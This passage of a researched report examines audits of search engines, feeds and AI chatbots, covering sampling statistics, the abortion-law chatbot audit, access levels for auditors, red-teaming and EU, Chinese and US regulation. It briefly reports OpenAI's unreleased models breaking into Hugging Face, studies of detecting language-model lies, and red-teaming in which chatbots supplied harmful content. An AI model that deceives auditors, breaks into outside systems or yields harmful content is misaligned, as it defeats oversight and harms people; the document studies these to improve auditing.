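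Bandy's review covers 62 audits, most from before 2020. Urman and colleagues screened 3,590 papers published up to the end of 2024, read 280 in full and kept 176. The reviews used slightly different categories, and a dash marks a category that a review did not use.

| What the audits examined | *Problematic Machine Behavior* | Urman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 25 | 78 |
| Recommendation | 8 | 55 |
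| Advertising | 12 | 20 |
| Generative AI | – | 13 |
| Pricing and e-commerce | 5 | 10 |
| Computer vision | 5 | – |
| Criminal justice | 4 | – |
| Language processing | 2 | – |
| User categorisation | – | 2 |
| Mapping | 1 | – |
| Translation | – | 1 |
| Spam detection | – | 1 |
| Monetisation | – | 1 |

The second column of figures adds up to 181, so a few papers must appear in more than one category. Criminal justice is missing from that column because Urman and colleagues left out systems that ordinary people can't use directly.

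The first audits of generative AI in the newer review date from 2023, and seven of the audits it covers examined ChatGPT. The true number is probably higher because, as Urman and colleagues point out, people who test generative models often don't call their work an algorithm audit, so a search for that term will miss it.

The scarcity of translation audits is harder to explain in this way. Google Translate had hundreds of millions of users for most of this period, yet only one audit examined translation. Auditors evidently didn't choose their subjects by number of users alone. They concentrated on Google Search, which 67 audits examined, and on English, the explicit focus of 132. None focused on Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers.

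### Choosing the questions

Auditors of search engines and chatbots both have to choose which queries to test, because people can type anything into either system. The choice is harder for a chatbot because small changes in wording or format can change the substance of the answer.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 factual questions based on same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026. The best systems got over 90% right when they could choose from four answers, but their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to write their own. People rarely give a chatbot answers to choose from, so the lower figure is closer to what the public gets.

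One solution is to take questions from real people. In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa based their questions on Reddit posts about abortion law in the United States, where each state has set its own rules since the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. In this pilot for a larger audit, they asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini six questions about each of three states. They ran every question three times in a private browser window and deleted the history between runs.

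Some of the questions were deliberately incomplete. Two asked whether a person has to wait for a D&C without giving the reason for the procedure, which doctors use for abortions and for other purposes. The researchers also told the chatbots to answer only yes or no. Where the law depended on the reason for the procedure, the only acceptable reply was to decline to answer without more information. A test with only clear questions would have missed the chatbots' weakness in handling incomplete ones.

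Another solution is to change one detail at a time, as in the older studies with matched job applications. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two models about the income limits for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The wording stayed the same except for the state. There were 153 questions, covering three limits for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave another state's current figure for 10 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol for 25, and each repeated the same wrong figure when asked again. Such an answer is easy to believe because the figure is a real limit in another state.

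### How many answers are enough

Search results can change from one hour to the next, so careful auditors run two identical accounts side by side to see how much the results differ by chance. Chatbots are designed to generate answers partly by chance, so a single correct answer shows that a chatbot can be right but not how often it is.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and an auditor wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For an error rate *p* and a margin *d*, the number of answers needed is

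*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.01, that is about 1,825 answers. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the auditor asks one question 1,825 times, the result applies only to that question. Asking 365 questions five times each is better, but a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If the correlation between repeats is 0.6, five answers to a question count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent answers. All 1,825 answers are then equivalent to about 537 independent ones, and the margin widens to 1.8 points.

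An auditor who wants an average error rate should therefore spend most of the budget on new questions. Repeating a question shows whether two people who ask the same thing get the same advice. In the abortion pilot, only 19% of the sets of three long answers were consistent, although Encarnación and Metaxa applied a strict test that counted a set as inconsistent even if the answers differed only in the sources they cited.

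The pilot also shows that a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Of its 108 long answers, 34% were wrong, but the margin of error would have been about nine percentage points either way even if the answers had all been independent.

Serious failures are often too rare to appear in a sample at all. If an auditor sees none in *n* independent answers, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible is the one that leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run:

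(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an audit checks 3,000 answers and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 700 million requests for practical guidance a day, so that rate would mean 700,000 failures a day. Lowering that upper limit to 700 a day would take three million answers without a failure. Generating them would cost around $3,000 at GPT-5's 2025 price of about 0.1 cents for a short answer, but paying experts $10 to check each one would cost $30 million.

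These calculations also assume that the auditor's questions resemble the ones people ask. Only the company has the records to check that.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Mejova, Robertson and colleagues (2025) audited the advertisements that Google showed to people searching for information about abortion. Crisis pregnancy centres, which don't provide abortions, placed 47% of the advertisements, and abortion clinics placed 30%. Classifying advertisers takes some judgment, but an auditor has to classify each one only once, however often its advertisements appear. An auditor of a chatbot has to judge every answer, because the chatbot may never give the same one twice.

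The person checking an answer needs something to compare it with. Feng took the correct Medicaid limits from an official data book and checked 102 of them against an independent source; 101 matched. But many wrong answers that matched another state's limit also matched an old limit for the right state, or its current limit calculated by another convention. For the same set of answers, counting every match with another state as a mix-up gave three to five times as many mix-ups as first checking each number against the right state's own records.

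Questions of opinion need a written scoring guide. The guide in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) separates two answers that many readers would treat as the same. It counts calling an issue genuinely balanced as taking a position, but counts declining to take sides and then describing both as a refusal. It also scores answers about abortion from 0 (a complete ban) to 10 (no restrictions).

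The result of an audit can depend more on the standard than on the system. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when bias and poor choice of sources also counted as failures.

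To save money, auditors often have a language model do the judging, which adds its own mistakes. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the judge catches 90% of those but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. It will mark 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.25%, of answers as wrong, nearly twice the true rate. The auditor can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions. If the judge catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the correct answers, then

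true error rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85, which is 5%. The correction works poorly when *c* and *f* are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

### The abortion law audit

Danaé Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania presented the full audit of chatbots on abortion law at a conference in 2026. The researchers first built a reference set of the law in every state, covering different procedures, limits by week of pregnancy, and exceptions for cases such as sexual assault. They then asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude realistic questions, collected thousands of answers, and compared them with the law.

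Accuracy averaged about 78% across the 50 states, ranging from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont. It was generally much lower in states with more abortion restrictions. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that this creates a "double burden", since the people with the least access to abortion also get the least reliable information about it.

The average of 78% would have hidden this. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so someone in North Dakota might have done better by guessing. The consequences of errors also differ from state to state. A woman who wrongly believes she has three more weeks to get an abortion may miss the legal deadline, and one who wrongly believes abortion is banned may not call a clinic.

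The pilot had found the opposite pattern. It covered only Alabama (which bans almost all abortions), Pennsylvania (which has many restrictions) and New Jersey (which sets no limit based on weeks of pregnancy). New Jersey had the most wrong answers, and Alabama had the highest share of correct ones. In one answer, ChatGPT invented a 24-hour waiting period for New Jersey.

Three states and two chatbots are too few to settle which pattern is right, so the larger audit deserves more weight. But the wording of the questions may explain part of the reversal. The pilot's questions were about waiting periods and restrictions, so a chatbot that tends to answer yes would look accurate in Alabama and inaccurate in New Jersey. If the question is whether an abortion is allowed, the same chatbot would look more accurate in permissive states than in restrictive ones. Auditors can test for this by asking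 every question in two versions, one where the correct answer is yes and one where it is no.

The researchers also combined the error rates with data on how many people are pregnant in each state and how far along they are. Metaxa said that, on an extremely conservative estimate, more than 1.3 million people could be getting incorrect information at any given time. This figure is best read as the number of people to whom the wrong answers would apply. The audit did not measure how many people ask a chatbot and believe its answer, a number that must be smaller.

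Companies have released newer models since the audit, but Feng's October 2026 results suggest that these can still confuse one state's rules with another's, at least for Medicaid. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on about one question in six.

### Models that change between tests

An audit of a chatbot can go out of date within weeks, because the company may replace the model or change its instructions without telling anyone. Ranking systems change too. X, for example, often adjusts its weights, and the posts in a feed change by the minute. Auditors of either kind of system therefore need to record when they ran each test and save what they saw.

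It can be hard to tell how an update has changed a generative model. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 98% in March to 2% in June. Many people took this as proof that the model had got worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version had almost always answered yes and the June version almost always no. The update had changed the model's usual answer, but neither version was good at the task.

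Developers can often request a dated version of a model through its programming interface, which lets an auditor repeat a test exactly. Most people, however, use the public chatbot, which adds its own instructions, filters and web search, and whose model may change the next day. Encarnación and Metaxa used the ordinary chat windows to test what the public was getting, which was slower because they copied every answer by hand.

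### Auditing the company, the model and the product

SABRE was one system run by one company for one purpose, so the airlines knew what to audit. A single language model may run a chatbot, a hiring tool and a bank's help desk, each from a different company. In 2023 Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed dividing the work into three kinds of audit:

- A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, including how it manages risk and who is responsible for a decision to release.
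- A model audit tests the model's abilities and weaknesses after training and before release.
- An application audit tests a finished product, both for whether it does what it should and for how it affects people over time.

The results of each audit should inform the others. For questions about abortion law, a governance audit would establish whether anyone at the company is responsible for checking legal answers. A model audit would test the model's answers about each state without web search, and an application audit would test the chatbot with web search on. If the chatbot then gives the wrong deadline for North Dakota, the model audit helps to show whether the error came from the model or from a page the chatbot found.

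Neumann and Singh's imaginary mental health chatbot failed because of how its parts interacted, and they explain why such failures are hard to trace. A product may add documents to the user's question, give the model instructions, include the user's history, block certain answers and reformat the rest. Different companies may control each step, and none of them can see the whole chain. Publishing the model's weights doesn't solve this, because the software around the model can stay secret. Agents make failures even harder to trace, because an agent may choose its tools separately for each request, so the auditor can't list the steps in advance.

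Application audits remain just as important, because users experience only a product's final output, whichever component produced it. But the source of a wrong answer matters to whoever has to fix it and to every other company that uses the same model.

### What outsiders can't see

Most of these audits rely on black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is not enough for a rigorous audit of a modern AI system. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one rare phrase, an auditor may ask millions of ordinary questions without finding the problem. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if another company uses the same model without the filter.

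With white-box access, auditors can examine the model's weights and the numbers it computes internally. They can use its gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or train it a little further to find out whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and might include the probability the model gave to each word. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material outside the model, such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

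Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much such access helps an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries and size. They scored the two detection tasks below on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Result with little access | Effect of more access |
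|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | Accurate, given enough queries and computing | Slight improvement |
| Detect a company that swaps in the response to a different query | 0.50 with yes-or-no outputs | Average rises to about 0.69 with every layer visible |
| Detect lies by a language model | 0.90 after 3,000 examples, without internal layers | 0.98 with one internal layer visible |

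The first result supports audits like Sweeney's, because an outsider with enough queries can detect differences between groups from the outputs. But an outsider who sees only the outputs can't tell whether the company is giving auditors special treatment. In the experiment, this held no matter how many queries the simulated auditor made.

Access to the model's internals helped auditors detect lies more than extra data did. An auditor with 100 examples and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 examples and no internal access. But lie detectors trained on one type of lie did poorly on others. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new types, and for some types, more access to the model lowered the score. White-box access therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor will recognise a new type of deception.

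The experiments were simulations, and the first two tasks used small models with five input features. Still, they suggest that the right level of access depends more on the auditor's question than on whether the system ranks or generates. An auditor can count a chatbot's wrong answers about the law with black-box access, but would need more access to detect that a feed operator is showing auditors a cleaned-up version of its feed.

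Outside auditors usually get only the access the company offers. After OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the website Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could pursue seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report. Metaxa hopes regulators will eventually require companies to give auditors data, as tax and financial auditors can already expect.

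### Audits, benchmarks and red-teaming

People often use "audit" for other kinds of test, such as benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU. Developers use the scores to compare models, which is easy because every model gets the same questions. But the questions may have leaked into a model's training data, and they may not resemble anything the public asks. A benchmark of abortion law might give each model one score out of 500. Metaxa's group also checked answers against a key, but broke the results down by state and estimated how many people the errors could affect.

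In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) pressed four chatbots over several messages to help with the kinds of harm that Canada's online safety law addresses. About one attack in three succeeded. Given the same request, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, and ChatGPT fell between the two. Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began.

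Steel and colleagues call this an audit, and it does compare products against a public standard. But the one-in-three success rate comes from people who were trying to cause a failure, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations turn harmful. A more skilled team might have succeeded more often, so a low success rate can reflect weak attacks as easily as a safe product.

Red-teaming suits failures that are unacceptable even once, such as giving someone instructions for a weapon, because random sampling would take millions of answers to find them. It gives little information about a fault like the one in North Dakota, which affected people asking honest questions.

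## What the law requires of each kind of system

When Danaé Metaxa's group chose to audit chatbots on abortion law, no American law required the companies to help or to correct the errors the group found. In the European Union, companies that run the largest feeds and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The EU has no equivalent requirement for generative models as such, but ChatGPT will soon come under the rules for search engines because it can search the web.

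### Laws for ranking systems

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates each of these services by name.

Once a year, the company has to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, elections and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It then pays an outside auditor to judge whether it met each duty. The auditor can't have sold it related consulting services in the previous 12 months. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't. The company must also offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and keep a public archive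 of advertisements.

Researchers can ask for data that is already public on the service instead of scraping it. If a national regulator has vetted them, they can also request internal data to study systemic risks. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They give users the right to switch off personalised recommendations, and they forbid algorithms that encourage addiction. A service that could influence public opinion must register its algorithm within ten working days of launch and submit a self-assessment. Regulators can inspect the service, but the rules don't require an independent auditor or give researchers access to data. The largest fine is 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, though regulators can also stop a service from posting new information.

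The Chinese rules classify generating content as a type of algorithmic recommendation, so regulators there could require a chatbot's owner to register it without first deciding whether it ranks or generates content.

### Laws for generative systems

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and for the products built on them. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's closest term to foundation models, must document how the model works, inform developers who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a similar model would qualify today. Meta's advertising model GEM probably would not, regardless of how much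 computing its training took, because it does not generate language, images or video.

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to bring in outside evaluators in most cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

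The product rules in Article 50 mainly require disclosure. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and a system that generates text, images, sound or video must mark its output in a way that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are deepfakes.

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's deadlines. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

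| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by systems already on sale before August, and a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
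| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The delay for older systems applies only to the requirement to mark output. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the delay does not cover chatbots or publishers of deepfakes.

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models in their first year, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office also takes complaints from companies that build on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's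 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Those companies may be the first to notice when a fault comes from the model rather than their own software.

China's measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that keeps its model private is exempt. Providers must use lawful training data, try to make answers accurate and label generated content. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard for this assessment requires the company, or a tester it hires, to check at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. The standard mostly covers banned political content, discrimination and other unlawful material, so a model that gives bad medical advice can still pass.

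California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

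New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that don't put lives in immediate danger. A new office within New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What researchers may see | Largest fine |
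|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU DSA | Platforms and search engines | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | Independent auditor each year, and the Commission | Public data, and internal data after vetting | 6% of turnover |
| China, 2022 | Recommendation services | Launch, if the service can influence opinion | The company, then the regulator | A short public filing | 100,000 yuan |
| EU AI Act, models | Providers of general-purpose models | Sale or release in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | The company, and the AI Office if it chooses | A summary of training data | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
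| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional users of generative systems | Sale or use in the EU | National authorities or the AI Office | The labels | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| China, 2023 | Generative services | Offering the service to the public | The company or a hired tester, then the regulator | A list of registered services | Set by other laws |
| California | Frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The company, which reports to the state | Published plans and model reports | $1 million per violation |
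| New York | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | The company, and a new state office | Published plans and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion under the DSA, $600 million under the AI Act's rules for models, and $1 million for a violation in California.

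### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT had 120 million monthly users in the EU by October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026), well over twice the threshold of 45 million. The Commission applies the threshold using companies' own figures (Euronews, 2025), so OpenAI's report was enough to start an assessment. The Commission hoped to finish by the end of March 2026 but took until 31 August. By then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million users for the six months to March, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

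The European Commission's decision made ChatGPT the third very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, after Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to people's prompts, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

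It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT those duties cover, because the 159.1 million people are users of its search function and many conversations involve no search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a local election. A request to name the candidates should come under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though misinformation could do more damage there.

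Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe how the rules could cover such conversations. OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and "its related systems", and the chat function could count as one of these. They also point out that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. But they compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission based on the social network and not on private messaging. That precedent could help OpenAI argue that ordinary chats fall outside the rules.

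The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, a category that includes social media and marketplaces. Stan argues that this would have given OpenAI a possible legal defence, since platforms generally aren't liable for what their users upload. The label would have implied that someone other than OpenAI supplied the answers. American courts applying Section 230 also face the question of who supplied a chatbot's answers.

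The search engine label also has a drawback, because it leaves unclear which advertising rules apply. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists the DSA's requirement to show who paid for each advertisement among the rules that matter for the newly designated services. But the DSA places that requirement, along with its ban on targeting advertisements at minors by profiling, in a section for online platforms. OpenAI must certainly keep a public archive of its advertisements, but it is less certain whether it must also meet the platform rules.

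Researchers may also get less from ChatGPT than from a social network. A right to public data is useful when people post in public, but a chatbot sends most of its answers to one person, so researchers will depend on vetted access to internal records. Such access has started slowly in Germany, where six of the eight applications the regulator had received by the end of 2025 were withdrawn, according to PPC Land.

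Designation also affects how the EU enforces the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, puts the AI Office in charge of enforcement for AI systems that are part of a designated service. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. But they are supposed to start with the risk assessment and audit that the DSA already requires. If those documents cover only ChatGPT's search function, officials will learn little from them about the rest of ChatGPT. The Commission needs a company's agreement before it can use information gathered under one law to enforce the other.

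### The first audits under the DSA

Platforms published the first DSA audits in November 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms conducted most of them. Most services failed at least one duty, and under the Commission's audit rules a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. A negative opinion was therefore not very informative, because a company could get one for an incomplete report or for a dangerous feed. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their audits left out several of the most disputed questions.

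The DSA doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can count the days a company took to answer a complaint, but has no agreed way to measure whether a feed does too much harm to teenagers. Auditors often relied on criteria that the company had helped to define.

Meta's record suggests that a known problem can persist despite yearly assessments and audits. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accuses the company of doing too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which had been shown to European users billions of times. Meta had identified the risk itself, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments, a period in which outside auditors examined the company at least twice. The Commission says it relied on public evidence, Meta's answers and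 complaints passed on by three national regulators, and it doesn't mention the audits by name.

These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply. TikTok is in a similar position. According to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), the Commission concluded in November 2026 that TikTok's feed could expose children and vulnerable people to harmful content, a conclusion the company called "fundamentally inaccurate".

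The Commission has also imposed fines. PPC Land lists €120 million for X, partly over its advertising archive, €200 million for the shopping platform Temu and €550 million for its competitor AliExpress. The Commission fined Temu for failing to assess the risk of illegal products properly, so submitting a report is not enough to comply with the DSA. Investigations can also bring changes without a fine. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief as saying that people no longer need up to 20 clicks to report illegal content.

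Enforcement and auditing are slow compared with how quickly chatbots change. Temu's fine came two years after its designation. The first designated services came under the additional duties in August 2023 and published their audits about 15 months later. On the same schedule, the public would see ChatGPT's first audit in spring 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the audited models several times.

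### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. The law applies to employers whose software replaces or substantially assists human judgment about applicants. These employers must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of it and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

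The auditor calculates the rate at which the software selects people from each racial group and sex, then divides each rate by the highest one. For the combined pymetrics applications, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.90. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. The city's rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, and this pooling hid the disparities at individual pymetrics positions.

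In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. If it decides the law doesn't apply, it doesn't have to publish either document.

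The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, since people can hardly complain about software they haven't been told an employer is using. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, while DiNapoli's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

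Local Law 144 has a clearer measure than the DSA but much weaker enforcement. Under the DSA, the European Commission decides which services to cover, can demand internal documents and can impose fines large enough to matter to a large company. New York City let employers decide whether the law covered their systems, and then mostly waited for complaints.

### What generative companies disclose

Generative models have no comparable record of compulsory audits, so the best evidence is about what companies disclose voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

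Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added companies that disclose little, including xAI, which scored 14. But the new companies don't account for the whole fall, because companies scored in the past also lost points: OpenAI fell by 14, Meta by 29 and the French developer Mistral by 37. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies with such customers generally scored higher than those selling to consumers.

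Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. No developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a high score might partly reflect memorised answers.

A high score in the index means that outsiders can find out more about a model. It doesn't mean that the model is safe, because a developer could describe a dangerous model in great detail.

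### A proposal for frontier audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check the leading developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine each company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, and look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

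Auditors would rate how much confidence their audit justifies on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for every developer no more than about a year behind the state of the art. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

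This scale is a sensible answer to audit-washing, because a company that passed a level 1 audit couldn't honestly claim that anyone had verified all its statements. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings expire when a model or its use changes too much, which addresses the worst weakness of a yearly audit.

Under the DSA and Local Law 144, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and follow standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as one has done for the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing, but that doesn't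 make the proposal wrong.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed making some of this compulsory in November 2026. His outline would require developers of frontier models to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

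Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The worry has some basis, because compliance has fixed costs. If testing and staff cost $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of a company's revenue if it takes in $20 billion, but 10% if it takes in $100 million.

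However, a revenue threshold like California's would exempt the smaller company. The waiting period would mainly slow the leading developers, including Anthropic, so it is poorly suited to protecting Anthropic's position. Sacks's objection is stronger against the testing requirements, especially if today's leading developers help write the standards or train the people who apply them.

### Gaps between the two sets of rules

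These laws do little to regulate a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe together. The AI Act requires the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine but sets no accuracy standard for general chatbots. California's law concerns catastrophes. If the same answer appears in a Google AI Overview, the DSA applies because Google Search is a designated service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether the overviews take readers from news sites. Researchers have no right to similar data about a chatbot outside any designated service.

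In January 2026 the Commission used the same route to investigate another chatbot. It opened a DSA case against X over Grok after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It could open the case because X was already a designated platform. A tool that made the same images on a small website would now fall under the AI Act's new ban, but not under the DSA's duties to assess and audit its risks.

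Neither set of rules covers mistakes that several systems share. A DSA auditor examines one service, and the AI Office can examine one model. Neither has to check whether ten employers reject the same applicant, or whether chatbots from several companies give the same wrong answer. Local Law 144 doesn't cover this either, because its ratios compare groups, not one person's results across many applications. Regulators could start by asking vendors for results that link each applicant across employers, as researchers did with pymetrics.

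Hiring also has the largest gap in timing. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will require employers' software to meet standards for accuracy, data quality and human supervision, but not until December 2027. While the AI Act was being drafted, the European Parliament proposed treating the recommender systems of very large social networks as high-risk too, but the final law left them to the DSA.

Models used only inside a company get the least outside inspection. China's measures on generative AI don't apply to models never offered to the public, and the EU's duties for models mostly depend on whether the developer has placed the model on the market. California does require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the state receives only summaries that the developers write themselves. A developer could therefore spend months using a powerful model to write software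 and train its successor before any independent auditor had a legal right to inspect the original model.
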